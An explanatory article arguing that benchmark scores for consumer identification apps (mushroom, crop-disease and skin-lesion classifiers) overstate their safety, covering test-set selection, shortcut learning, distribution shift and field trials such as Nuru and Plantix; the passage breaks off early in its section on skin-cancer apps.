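# Why fine-grained recognition benchmarks overstate the safety of consumer identification apps

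## What a recognition benchmark measures

Consumer identification apps use a phone photograph to name an object, such as a wild mushroom, a mole on the user's arm or a spotted tomato leaf. This is fine-grained recognition, which means telling apart categories that look alike, such as two mushroom species, or a harmless mole and a melanoma. Researchers compare the models behind the apps on benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of images with a fixed scoring rule. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark of Danish mushroom photographs, reports that models often reach 85–95% accuracy on the popular older image sets. A user who is about to eat something, or to put off seeing a doctor, might take such a figure for a measure of safety. Nobody designed it as one, and it works badly as one because of how researchers pick the test photographs and count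 the errors.

### The apps and their users

Species apps are the largest group. Truong and Van der Wal (2024), in *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps*, searched the two main app stores and found 250 apps that identify wild species or related things such as house plants, pets and rocks. They obtained detailed information on 219 of them and estimated 199 million downloads in total. Apps for wild and cultivated plants accounted for about four fifths of the downloads, and mushroom apps for 7.3 million. Only seven of the 250 apps had support from an academic institution.

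A consortium of French research organisations runs Pl@ntNet, a free plant identification app. INRAE's *Pl@ntNet, a success story* (2026) reports nearly 25 million users over the app's ten years, while Futura-Mobility reports 20 million a year. The app handles up to two million identifications on a busy day, according to *Collaborative AI for plant biodiversity monitoring* (Bonnet, Joly and colleagues, 2024). Far more people use general image search. Google says more than 1.5 billion people a month search with Lens, its camera search tool, though only some of those searches are for plants or mushrooms.

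Most people open a plant app out of curiosity. But Pierre Bonnet and Alexis Joly, who lead Pl@ntNet, say in The Conversation's *Introducing a new citizen science nature app* (2026) that they get many requests about fruits and berries, probably from people who want to know if they can eat them. Some commercial mushroom apps encourage that use. Truong and Van der Wal describe one that sells a recipe extension and another that lets users buy and sell wild mushrooms.

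Skin-lesion apps return a risk level or the name of a condition, and the user then decides whether to see a doctor. SkinVision, a Dutch app, rates a photographed spot as low, medium or high risk. Health insurers in the Netherlands have paid for it since 2019, and by 2021 it was available to 2.2 million insured people, about 1% of whom took it up, according to The Hospitalist. Skinive, a competitor, says it has passed one million downloads and six million processed images, IT Brief UK reports. In May 2026, a European dermatologists' task force counted 38 apps that use AI to detect skin cancer, and only 32% disclosed the extent of their clinical validation, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026).

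With a plant-disease app, a farmer photographs a sick crop and gets the name of a disease or pest, along with treatment advice. The best-known is Plantix, whose makers report 40 million downloads, 8 million active users a year and 200,000 farmers a week. GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI* gives 135 million downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure, so the lower number is safer to use. FAO's *Plantix Crop Doctor* put the share of users in India at 80% in the year to February 2023. Farmers often buy something after a diagnosis, and the company has built a business on this by selling manufacturers a placement that shows their product three times with each matching diagnosis. Pl@ntNet has moved into the same field, and CIRAD's *Identifying plant diseases using artificial intelligence* (2026) announced that Pl@ntNet's disease service was open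 for public testing.

People also use general chatbots instead of specialised apps. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, 25% said they use chatbots to find the cause of their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Both figures cover health questions in general, with or without a picture.

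### From labelled photographs to a score

The model inside such an app is usually an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The Danish mushroom app is a convenient example because *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly every stage of it.

A recognition benchmark begins with labeled photographs. Volunteers upload photographs to the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a public recording project, and propose a species for each find. Software gives each proposal a reliability score from 1 to 100, based on how common the species is, where and when it normally grows, and how often that volunteer has been right before. Other users can agree, which raises the score, or propose a different name. A name is approved when its score reaches 80, but a small group of experts can approve or reject any name regardless of the score.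 A test's reference standard is the method it relies on for the correct answers. Here that method is a weighted community vote under expert supervision, while other tests use DNA or, for a mole, the examination of tissue under a microscope.

The researchers used these records to build a curated dataset, which is a set of images chosen, cleaned and labelled by researchers. They kept only photographs taken before the end of 2020 and species with more than 30 images, which left 295,938 images of 1,604 species. They then randomly assigned nine tenths of each species' images to the training set and the rest to the test set.

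Training consists of many small corrections. The network receives a training image and produces a score for every species on its list, with the scores adding up to one. The training program compares these scores with the image's label and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right species would score slightly higher next time. In the Danish case, the program started with networks that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of everyday images, then went through the training set 100 times.

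The network's weights stay fixed during the test. For each test image, the network scores the possible names and ranks them by score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the right name ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks among the first five. On 14,391 photographs that users submitted during 2021, the team's best type of network reached 83.0% top-1 and 93.8% top-5 accuracy. So for roughly one photograph in nine, the right name was in the top five but not first.

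Both measures count every photograph equally, and common species therefore dominate them. Macro-averaged F1 counts every species equally instead. For each species one calculates the precision *P* (of the images that received this name, the share that really show the species) and the recall *R* (of the images that really show the species, the share that received its name). These combine into

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

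and the macro average is the plain mean of F1 over all species. The two kinds of measure can lie far apart. In the *FungiTastic* tests the network with the highest top-1 accuracy on the full set, 70.2%, had a macro-averaged F1 of 39.8%, because it did much worse on species with few photographs. Anyone worried about a rare poisonous species should look at the second number, or better still at the recall for that species alone.

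A random split also makes the test photographs resemble the training photographs, which the score does not reveal. Both parts come from the same phones, woods, seasons and contributors, with their habits of framing a picture, in about the same proportions, and have about the same mix of common and rare species. A random split can also divide a single specimen. The *FungiTastic* records hold about 630,000 photographs from some 350,000 finds, almost two per find, and shuffling the images without regard to the find could put the cap of one mushroom in the training part and its gills in the test part. The network would then be tested on a mushroom it was trained on, on the same moss and in the same light. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues object that real use looks nothing like this, since developers collect the training data well before anyone uses the app and the world changes in between. They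 split their own set by year, with everything up to the end of 2021 for training, 2022 for tuning and 2023 for the final test. One version of the test includes species absent from the training data.

Using newer photographs does not by itself make a test hard. The same type of network scored 83.0% on the 2021 photographs and 80.5% on the random test part of the 2020 set. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in their species and in how many pictures they take from each find. But like the 2020 photographs, the 2021 ones came from the same volunteer community through the same project, and they entered the test only after the community or an expert had approved a name.

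It is easy to overlook that a benchmark limited to confirmed labels leaves out the photographs nobody could identify. On iNaturalist, a large platform, amateurs and experts name each other's wildlife photographs. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* explains that staff test its model on 1,000 random observations from each major group of organisms, all with community-confirmed names and none seen in training, and count the model right when it agrees with the community. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reports that a 2024 version, which covered 94,758 species and other groupings, averaged 90.7% on this test. Holding back whole observations prevents photographs of the same specimen from being split between training and test, but the test still excludes blurred or half-eaten specimens that never received a confirmed name. Such exclusions may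 cover most of what users send. By mid-2024, Pl@ntNet had received 1.1 billion queries, of which users had shared 22.4 million, and 9 million, less than 1% of the total, had a validated name, according to Bonnet and colleagues.

Field performance is how well a system does on the images its intended users take in ordinary use, and it can differ from a benchmark score for several reasons. Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or test a model and those it is given in use. For example, a model may be trained or tested on laboratory photographs of single leaves on a plain background, then used on a farmer's picture of a whole plant in the wind. Selection bias arises when the test cases are not representative of the cases the system will be used on, as when a skin study tests only moles that a specialist had already decided to remove. Label noise means wrong or uncertain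 labels, which cause the model to learn mistakes when they are in the training data and can cause right answers to be marked wrong, or wrong answers right, when they are in the test data.

An accuracy figure means little without the set of photographs it was measured on. Rob Strey, a founder of Plantix, told GSMA that the app's accuracy exceeds 90%, while human experts typically achieve 60–70%. To know what either number means for a farmer, a reader would need the photographs, the reference standard and the list of possible answers.

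### Accuracy and danger

Even if a test used the right photographs, accuracy could still mislead, because it gives every error the same weight. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show harmful objects, a system that calls everything harmless is 99% accurate but misses all 10.

Medical testing has a vocabulary that keeps such a system from looking good. Prevalence is the share of harmful cases among all those submitted, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the system flags as harmful (the same quantity as recall, for the category "harmful"). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes as harmless. Accuracy is a mixture of the last two, with the prevalence setting the proportions:

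accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

At a prevalence of 1%, sensitivity contributes at most one percentage point to overall accuracy. A second, hypothetical system, which flags nine of the ten harmful objects and wrongly flags 50 of the 990 harmless ones, illustrates the effect on a ranking.

| | Calls everything harmless | Flags 9 harmful and 50 harmless objects |
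|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 99% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy at 20% prevalence | 80% | 94.0% |
| Harmful objects missed in the 1,000 photographs | 10 | 1 |

The useless system has the higher accuracy as long as harmful objects are rare. At a prevalence of 20%, the other system is more accurate, although neither has changed. Benchmark builders set the prevalence when they choose the images, and there is no reason to expect it to match the prevalence in photographs people take in a wood in October.

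Presenting something harmful as harmless is also a more dangerous error than the reverse, which is a false alarm. The *FungiTastic* paper observes that with mushrooms, the first error can kill, while the second at worst leaves an empty basket. A species benchmark that scores only whether the name is right penalises confusing two edible species as much as identifying a deadly death cap as an edible species. Top-5 accuracy is even more lenient, because it counts the death cap as recognised when its name is fifth, below four edible species.

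What users do with an answer depends partly on how the app presents it. The Danish app shows the ten most likely species and always displays a warning against relying on it to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones. It hides the probabilities because its makers feared that a high probability would tempt somebody to eat a toxic mushroom. If no species scores above 0.5, it labels the identification uncertain. This is close to abstention, which means withholding a name or requesting more information instead of answering. According to INRAE, Pl@ntNet does show a confidence level with each suggestion. Truong and Van der Wal worry that users may read a probability as a definite identification, and they found that built-in warnings were rare outside mushroom apps.

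People who identify something correctly can still make a poor decision about what to do next. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports a randomised study of 2,345 US consumers in which an AI skin app made people better at naming conditions but only modestly improved their decisions about what to do. Misidentifying foraged food, meanwhile, injures nobody if the user has an expert check it before cooking. The harm rate (injuries or losses per use or per user over a stated period) therefore depends on how often people act on an answer without a second check, which an image test does not measure.

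## Plant disease: from laboratory leaves to farm photographs

Crop disease is a good first case because a single paper reports both the high score and the low one. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained networks on PlantVillage, a free collection of 54,306 leaf photographs covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. Each photograph belongs to one of 38 classes, which pair a crop with a disease or with good health. Their best network correctly classified 99.35% of the photographs held back from training. A related network correctly classified 31.4% of 121 pictures from other sources.

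The networks of 2016 are long obsolete. But researchers still train and test on PlantVillage, and they still get both kinds of number.

### The 2016 result

The team trained many variants of two network designs, using photographs in colour, in grey, or with the background cut away. They used between 80% and 20% of the photographs for training, and even at 20% the best network scored 98.2% on the rest. Mohanty and colleagues took this as evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training images instead of learning something general. The result does make it unlikely that the network memorised individual leaves, but the network could still have learned something that all the photographs of a disease share and that has nothing to do with the disease.

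The 121 outside pictures came from a Bing image search. One of the researchers checked them by eye and kept those from trusted sources, such as agricultural extension services, which advise farmers. A sample that small leaves about eight percentage points of uncertainty on either side of the 31.4%. Random guessing would score 2.6%, so the network had clearly learned something about disease. Its top five predictions included the right class 52.9% of the time, and giving it the crop's name raised the score to 47.9%. However, an extension service usually publishes a picture because it shows the symptoms well, so a farmer's own snapshot would probably be harder to classify.

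*Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* acknowledges that PlantVillage shows single leaves, face up, on a plain background, while many diseases appear on the underside of the leaf or on other parts of the plant. The authors expected more, and more varied, data to be enough to raise accuracy substantially. The journal version presents the method as a supplement to existing diagnosis, on the grounds that laboratory tests are always more reliable than judging symptoms by eye.

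### What a plain background gives away

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) suspected a bias in how the photographs were taken, which more data might not fix. The photographers picked each leaf, placed it against a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with a single camera, on sunny and cloudy days. If they photographed most of the leaves with one disease in one session, the background shade, daylight colour and sharpness of focus would correlate with the label. Training strengthens any feature that raises the score of the right class, whether it is a ring of dead tissue or a bluish tint in the corner. Researchers call reliance on incidental features like the tint shortcut learning. A random split puts other pictures from the same session into the test set, where the tint works just as well, although it is useless in a farmer's field.

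To test how well the background alone predicts the class, Noyan reduced every photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the edges. These pixels show only background. A random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, still classified 49.0% of the test images correctly. As a control, Noyan repeated the test on a well-known set of handwritten digits, whose edges should carry no information. The classifier got 11.7% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

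Noyan compares the 49.0% with the 2.6% expected from a random choice among 38 classes. That baseline is a little too low, because the classes differ in size (PlantVillage has 1,000 pictures each of two potato blights but only 152 of healthy potato leaves) and a classifier can beat it just by learning which classes are common. This hardly matters for a result of 49.0%, but it weakens Noyan's second experiment, which tested whether cutting away the background solves the problem. A classifier given only a measure of each picture's blur was right for 11.7% of the full photographs, and for 10.0% when the blur was measured on the cut-out leaf alone. Noyan concludes that the way a picture was taken affects how the leaf appears, as well as the background. That seems right, but the 2016 paper has better evidence for it, because the network that scored 31.4% on outside pictures had been trained on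 cut-out leaves.

The eight pixels prove that a shortcut was available, but it is harder to establish whether networks that see the whole leaf rely on it. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained several networks on PlantVillage and tested them on 252 pictures from PlantDoc, a collection of leaves photographed in natural surroundings. The best network's accuracy fell from 99.77% to 28.57%, and that of their own miniature network fell from 98.88% to 13.10%. They then made heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. In every example they show, more than 80% of the influence lay outside the leaf, even in some pictures that the network correctly called healthy. This fits the shortcut explanation, but there are only a few examples, and the figure depends on how one outlines the leaf. The examples are also all field pictures, on which the network was failing anyway,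 so they can't be used to work out how much of the 99.77% came from backgrounds.

New datasets are still collected in much the same way. *AgroVisNet* (2026) introduces a benchmark of radish, potato and pointed gourd diseases. Local agronomists identified the diseased plots in advance, and the team then harvested specimens and used ordinary phones to photograph each from five angles under controlled light. Choosing the plots beforehand was meant to exclude plants with incidental stress, but a farmer might photograph a thirsty or underfed plant because it looks sick.

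Even a second dataset may not provide an independent check. The classifier in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) classified 771 of 772 PlantVillage maize leaves correctly, a result its authors call optimistic because they had used the same images to decide when to stop training. They also found that another public maize dataset contained near-copies of their training images. The classifier flagged all 800 diseased leaves in a sample of these copies, so anyone who had mistaken that dataset for an independent test would have reported perfect recall.

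### A cassava app in a Tanzanian field

A model trained on photographs from real fields also lost much of its performance, so plain backgrounds can't be the only cause. In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) built a phone app for cassava, a staple root crop in much of Africa. Their training photographs came from experimental fields in Tanzania, and three cassava experts agreed on the labels. From a larger collection, the team picked 2,415 images with the most severe symptoms, hoping that a network trained on the clearest cases would also recognise milder ones and allow earlier detection.

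The network is an object detector that draws a box around each affected leaflet and names the condition. The team set it to show a box only when its confidence reached 85%. For the field test, an expert chose 120 leaves, 40 for each of three conditions: two viral diseases, cassava mosaic and cassava brown streak, and green mite damage. Half of the leaves had mild symptoms and half had pronounced ones. Each leaf had about six leaflets, which made roughly 720 diseased leaflets. The researchers first photographed the leaves with a phone and ran the network on the photos. Then they pointed the running app at the same leaves and recorded the screen for ten seconds.

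They made the app's task easier by working under cloud or holding an umbrella over the leaf, wiping off dirt and water, and keeping the phone parallel to the leaf with every leaflet in the frame.

| Test images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back photographs, pronounced symptoms | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
| Field stills, pronounced symptoms | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Field video, pronounced symptoms | 89.6% | 39.8% | 0.48 |
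| Field stills, mild symptoms | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| Field video, mild symptoms | 81.2% | 15.8% | 0.25 |

On the field stills most like the training images, F1 fell by 32%, almost entirely because recall fell. When the app draws a box around an obviously diseased leaflet, the label is usually right. But it leaves about 61% of such leaflets unmarked, and about 83% of leaflets with mild symptoms. These omissions are dangerous, even though the app displays nothing false, because a farmer will probably assume an unmarked leaflet is healthy.

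The harm from a missed infection depends on how the disease is controlled. According to *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020), farmers control both viral diseases by planting resistant varieties, removing infected plants early and taking cuttings only from healthy stems. An infected plant that the app misses stays in the field, where it can infect its neighbours, and the farmer may use its stems to plant the next crop. Removing infected plants helps most while their symptoms are still mild, but that is also when the app most often misses them.

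A farmer judges a plant by more than one leaflet. If the misses were independent, the app would miss all six leaflets of a leaf about 5% of the time (0.607⁶) when symptoms are pronounced and about 33% of the time (0.832⁶) when they are mild. That assumption is too generous to the app, because the leaflets of one leaf share the same light, camera angle and stage of disease. Mrisho and colleagues later tested the app under its present name, PlantVillage Nuru, and it was right about only 22 of 90 leaves from plants with mild symptoms. Some of those leaves had no visible symptoms, so part of that shortfall was unavoidable.

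Since the researchers had controlled the light, the dirt and the framing, other causes must account for most of the drop. One is symptom stage, because the network had trained only on severe cases. Another may be the camera, since the training images came from a 20-megapixel digital camera and the field images from a phone. Movement also seems to matter for brown streak, which discolours the leaf faintly and without clear edges. On leaves with pronounced symptoms, the network's recall for the disease was 32.5% on stills and 21.0% on video, and Ramcharan and colleagues suspect motion blur and video compression. The 85% threshold also contributed, since a lower one would have caught more diseased leaflets, though with more false boxes. The researchers recommend tuning such models with recall in mind.

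### How much is the camera and how much is the field

The cassava test can't show whether field images are harder for any model or just unlike the ones this model trained on. A 2025 experiment by Polder, Blok and colleagues, in *A Smart Camera With Integrated Deep Learning Processing for Disease Detection*, comes close to separating these explanations. The camera rides on a tractor or trolley and guides a sprayer, but the same experimental design would suit a phone app. The researchers trained a detector on images from earlier years and other cameras, including phones, then tested it on images from commercial vineyards, orchards and carrot fields. They then retrained it with images from the new camera and ran it on the same test images again.

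Retraining raised F1 from 34.8% to 66.3% for downy mildew on grapes, from 5.5% to 45.1% for apple scab, and from 4.2% to 42.1% for a leaf blight of carrots. Because the test images stayed the same, the gains show roughly how much distribution shift had lowered the scores. In the vineyard, the retrained detector found 61 of 105 diseased leaves instead of 47, and its false boxes fell from 118 to 18. The remaining errors came mostly from the difficulty of the images, in which leaves hid other leaves, the moving camera caused blur, and the carrot lesions were tiny.

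Growers in the apple orchard had sprayed copper sulphate to keep the scab from spreading, and the coating changed how the leaves looked, reflecting the sun in a way that the earlier images had not shown. *Rooting out plant diseases*, Charles Darwin University's account of a recent review, lists the more familiar causes of error: changing light, overlapping leaves, cluttered backgrounds and uneven image quality.

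### Newer networks on field photographs

Newer kinds of network reduce the loss. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) trained seven networks to classify PlantVillage potato leaves as early blight, late blight or healthy, then tested them on 945 field and web photographs, including 224 submitted through a phone app. The three convolutional networks, an older type that builds up its answer from small neighbouring patches of the image, reached macro-averaged F1 scores of 30% to 34%. The four vision transformers, which learn how patches of the image relate to one another, scored 35% to 61%.

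The best score, 66.3%, came from CLIP, a 2021 model with no training on plant disease. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned pictures to place images and texts in a common mathematical space, where a picture lies close to a description that fits it. The researchers wrote six descriptions for each answer, such as a leaf with brown spots ringed in yellow, and CLIP chose the answer whose descriptions lay closest to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is given no labelled examples of the task. CLIP was also not trained on the PlantVillage backgrounds, so it could not have learned to rely on them.

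These results undercut any claim that models trained on clean images must perform far worse in the field. But the test offered only three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and a score of 66% is still far from reliable enough to justify buying fungicide. CLIP's training data and 281 of the test pictures also both came from the internet, so they may overlap. In the one failure the authors discuss in detail, CLIP matched a leaf with early blight to a description of a vibrant plant with no signs of infection, because the photograph did not show the symptoms clearly.

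### What farmers send, and what Plantix returns

All of these tests used photographs that someone had selected. The best evidence of what farmers send comes from FarmerChat, an advice service run by the development organisation Digital Green. OpenAI's GPT-4o first checks whether a photograph is usable, then Plantix, the crop-disease app described earlier, supplies the diagnosis. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) followed about 1.16 million photographs, nearly all from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Their subjects included single leaves, whole fields, hands and farm animals.

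The quality check rejected 46.8% of the photographs that it judged. Of those that went on to Plantix, 27.0% came back without the name of a crop. Overall, 52% of the submitted photographs led to a named crop, which is a step before diagnosing any disease. The rejections don't prove that the photographs were bad, since GPT-4o sometimes gave different verdicts on the same image and nobody has yet counted how many usable photographs it rejected. Still, a benchmark of confirmed, well-framed leaves omits a large share of the photographs this service receives.

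The same paper compares Plantix with possible replacements on 10,335 of these photographs. Plantix named the right crop for 91.5% of them, but this excludes the 12.5% of eligible photographs for which it gave no crop name. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 80%. Plantix gave no disease or pest diagnosis for 36% of the photographs that had a reference label. Digital Green's own best network gave the exact reference name 30.7 percentage points more often than Plantix.

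That last comparison needs some caution because the labels came from a vote among five AI models, and no expert checked them at scale. Digital Green's network had trained on labels from the same kind of vote, so some of its lead may just reflect agreement about names. Digital Green also set out to replace a service that it found too inflexible. The paper's counts of rejected and unnamed photographs are more reliable because they don't depend on the vote.

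The benchmark's classes are also too narrow for the farmers' photographs. The service diagnosed nitrogen deficiency more often than any other problem in both India and Nigeria, and potassium deficiency was also among the top three in India. None of PlantVillage's 38 classes is a nutrient deficiency, so a classifier trained on them has to label a nitrogen-starved leaf either healthy or infected, and both labels are wrong.

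Plantix's makers are much more positive, saying that its accuracy of more than 90% holds for field images. *Plant protection application app*, from ICRISAT, an international institute for dryland crops, puts it above 93% in farmers' fields. An earlier field test involving ICRISAT's own experts found lower accuracy. The PlantwisePlus Blog (2020) reports that they and colleagues from two other organisations tried the app on 900 cases from India's 2019 monsoon season. At first it was right in just over 51% of cases. After a change to its confidence setting, it returned a list of up to three diseases, with the right one at the top in 75% of cases and somewhere on the list in 80%. If the testers chose the new setting after seeing how the app did on these cases, the 75% overstates its accuracy. The project had also just supplied the app with 52,000 expert-checked training images of 19 diseases,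 so these results were probably close to the best it could achieve at the time.

Plantix has changed a lot since 2019 and may well do better now. The company's *The dataset behind the diagnoses* lists eight independent studies, but they don't establish whether it does. One rated 17 apps for overall quality and ranked Plantix first, and the descriptions of the other seven mention no field trial of its accuracy.

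Smaller apps often have very limited field tests. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (2026) compares its app with one technician on 19 pods and reports agreement on 16 (84.2%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 94%. In all three disagreements, the app wrongly diagnosed pod borer, an insect pest, and one of these pods was healthy.

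### Models trained on field photographs

One reply is that developers should train on realistic photographs, as some already have with good results. *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks* describes CerealConv, a network trained on photographs of wheat growing in fields and glasshouses, sorted into healthy plants and four leaf diseases. CerealConv reached 97.05% accuracy and, on a subset of the images, scored 2% higher than the best of the trained pathologists who took the same test. The researchers also masked parts of the images and found that the network was using the right information.

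This addresses the objection about plain backgrounds, but it doesn't show how well the network would work on another farm, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Polder and colleagues found that F1 for grape mildew was 66% when the detector had trained on images from the same camera and 35% when it had not, even though both sets of images came from the field. The test conditions also favored the network over the pathologists. A pathologist standing in the crop can turn the leaf over, look at the plants around it, and give an answer outside the five categories.

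Digital Green's replacement network may support this reply better. It was trained on tens of thousands of pictures from farmers' phones in several countries, and it named the crop correctly in 95.4% of test images. But naming the crop is the easier part of the job, and the test covered only the 20 most common crops.

### Compared with the farmer's own eye

An app can be useful without matching a pathologist, because many farmers have no pathologist to ask and an imperfect app may still beat their own judgement. Mrisho and colleagues tested this for Nuru. They projected 170 photographs of cassava leaves for 15 seconds each and asked 60 people to mark what each leaf had. Ten experts had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers gave Nuru the same test from a laptop screen in 2018, and tested a newer version in the same way in 2020.

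| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Trained extension officers | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Untrained extension officers | 32% |
| Trained farmers | 23% |
| Untrained researchers | 21% |
| Untrained farmers | 12% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for people, 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers, but the ranking is the same. Nuru's lead over farmers is too large to dismiss. The choice of phone mattered much more in 2018, when scores ranged from 30% to 54% across four phone models, than in 2020, when they ranged from 62% to 68% across five.

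The test favours the app in some ways. On their own farms, farmers see whole plants over weeks, and they know the variety and what the field looked like last year. In the test, they saw one leaf on a screen for 15 seconds. Untrained researchers did no better than trained farmers, which suggests that the test largely measures whether somebody has learned to recognise these particular conditions. People who developed the app also co-wrote the study.

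In the field, Nuru was right for 59% of single leaves from plants with mosaic disease, 56% for mite damage and only 21% for brown streak. Checking six leaves per plant, three high and three low, raised these figures to 93%, 93% and 73%. The app now recommends this, and it takes the farmer only a minute or so, but it probably causes more false alarms. Nuru correctly passed 90% of single leaves from healthy plants. If one flagged leaf were enough for a diagnosis and the errors were independent, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of healthy plants would pass all six checks. The errors are surely not independent, and the true figure could be much better, but the test included just five healthy plants, too few to tell.

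Laboratory tests for the viruses in 75 plants showed that the experts who set the standard were right about mosaic disease in 95% of cases and about brown streak in 81%. Most of their errors on brown streak involved infected plants with few or no symptoms, whose infection no photograph could have revealed. Errors in expert labels matter even more for skin and species datasets.

Using Nuru for two weeks did little to improve users' own skill. Extension officers in Kenya improved from 35% to 50% after a training course, then stayed at about 50% after using the app. Any benefit therefore comes from following the app's answers, so its errors directly affect the farm.

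### Pesticide and lost yield

If an app misses a disease, the farmer may leave it untreated while it spreads and destroys part of the harvest. If the app reports a disease that isn't there or names the wrong cause, the farmer may pay for a pesticide that does no good. A fungicide won't cure a virus or a shortage of nitrogen, and needless spraying adds to pollution and helps fungi become resistant.

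Some misdiagnoses do far more harm than others. Mistaking mite damage for a virus could lead a farmer to pull up a plant that would have produced a crop, whereas mistaking one cassava virus for the other does little damage because the farmer should remove the plant either way. Among FarmerChat photographs with a named crop, Plantix classified 69% as healthy in Ethiopia and 33% in India. The same rate of false alarms on healthy plants would therefore lead to about twice as many needless treatments per photograph in Ethiopia.

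Almost all the direct evidence of such harm is anecdotal, and some of it favours the apps. A Kenyan farmer told China Daily (2026) that misdiagnosis used to lead farmers to spray the wrong chemicals and damage their crops, and that the PlantVillage+ app now helps prevent this. The article also quotes a sales representative for the app. The Xylom reports that farmers in Tanzania rely heavily on shops that sell farm chemicals, which often push the most profitable pesticides. Any estimate of net harm would have to compare the apps' advice with that of the shops, and account for commercial pressure on the apps too, since Plantix charges manufacturers to show their products beside its diagnoses.

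Researchers know how to measure effects on farms. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* reports a randomised trial with 13,675 rice farmers in India, in which access to digital advice modestly raised yields and made crop loss much less likely. In areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, it cut severe crop loss by up to 21%. But the service gave general advice and did not diagnose photographs. A survey of nearly 1,000 chilli farmers in southern India, described by the PlantwisePlus Blog in June 2026, linked digital plant-health tools to lower input costs and higher profits. It covered a group of tools, so it can't isolate the effect of a correct or incorrect diagnosis.

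According to ATAI's *Improving farmers’ access to digital extension for pest and disease management*, which describes a pilot study of photo diagnosis with Nuru in Kenya, there is little evidence on how digital tools affect pest and disease control. Researchers are running a larger trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages until March 2027, with productivity and income among the outcomes, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. Such a trial can show whether the whole service makes farmers better off on average. To measure how much pesticide is wasted or harvest is lost because of wrong answers, the researchers would also have to record what was really wrong with each plant and what the farmer did about it.

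## Skin-lesion apps: who chooses the mole and takes the photograph

The cassava researchers gave their app and their human volunteers the same photographs. Dermatologists have been compared with computers in the same way many times, and the results led to the claim that software recognises skin cancer as well as a specialist does. In those contests, specialists had already chosen which spot to photograph and taken a usable picture of it, but someone using a skin app at home has to do both.

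### Contests on curated images

Most contests concern melanoma, which accounts for about 4% of skin cancers but up to 75% of skin-cancer deaths, according to Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*. The pictures usually come from public collections of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lit magnifying lens held against the skin. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a systematic review, reports that networks often beat specialists on such collections, a setting it calls artificial. On one open set of challenge images, a phone app detected 80.0% of melanomas (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out melanoma in 95.0% of the other lesions (its specificity), against 89.4% and 64.4% for 157 dermatologists. The app was right more often overall but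 missed nearly twice as many melanomas.

High scores also depend on testing algorithms on diagnoses that were in their training data. In a 2019 competition, algorithms were on average only 6% accurate on conditions absent from that data, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*. Networks trained on PlantVillage similarly fail on nutrient deficiencies, which their training data doesn't include. Stray hairs and pen marks on the skin also lowered the skin algorithms' accuracy.

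Newer models do better but still miss cancers, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The Institut national du cancer's *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* describes a comparison of three models with 652 doctors on 100 cases. Doctors with more than ten years' experience named the right condition 74.2% of the time, and a recent model called PanDerm did so 72.2% of the time, as McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*. AI was better at separating cancers from harmless lesions, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, because of its specificity of 94–97%. If those figures belong to the same model, its sensitivity was only about 70%. The doctors accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

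### Nine studies of six apps

In a 2013 test of four consumer apps on 188 lesions, 60 of them melanomas, sensitivity ranged from 6.8% to 98.1%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer smartphone apps not accurate for melanoma detection*. The app with the highest sensitivity sent each picture to a dermatologist, while the others relied on software.

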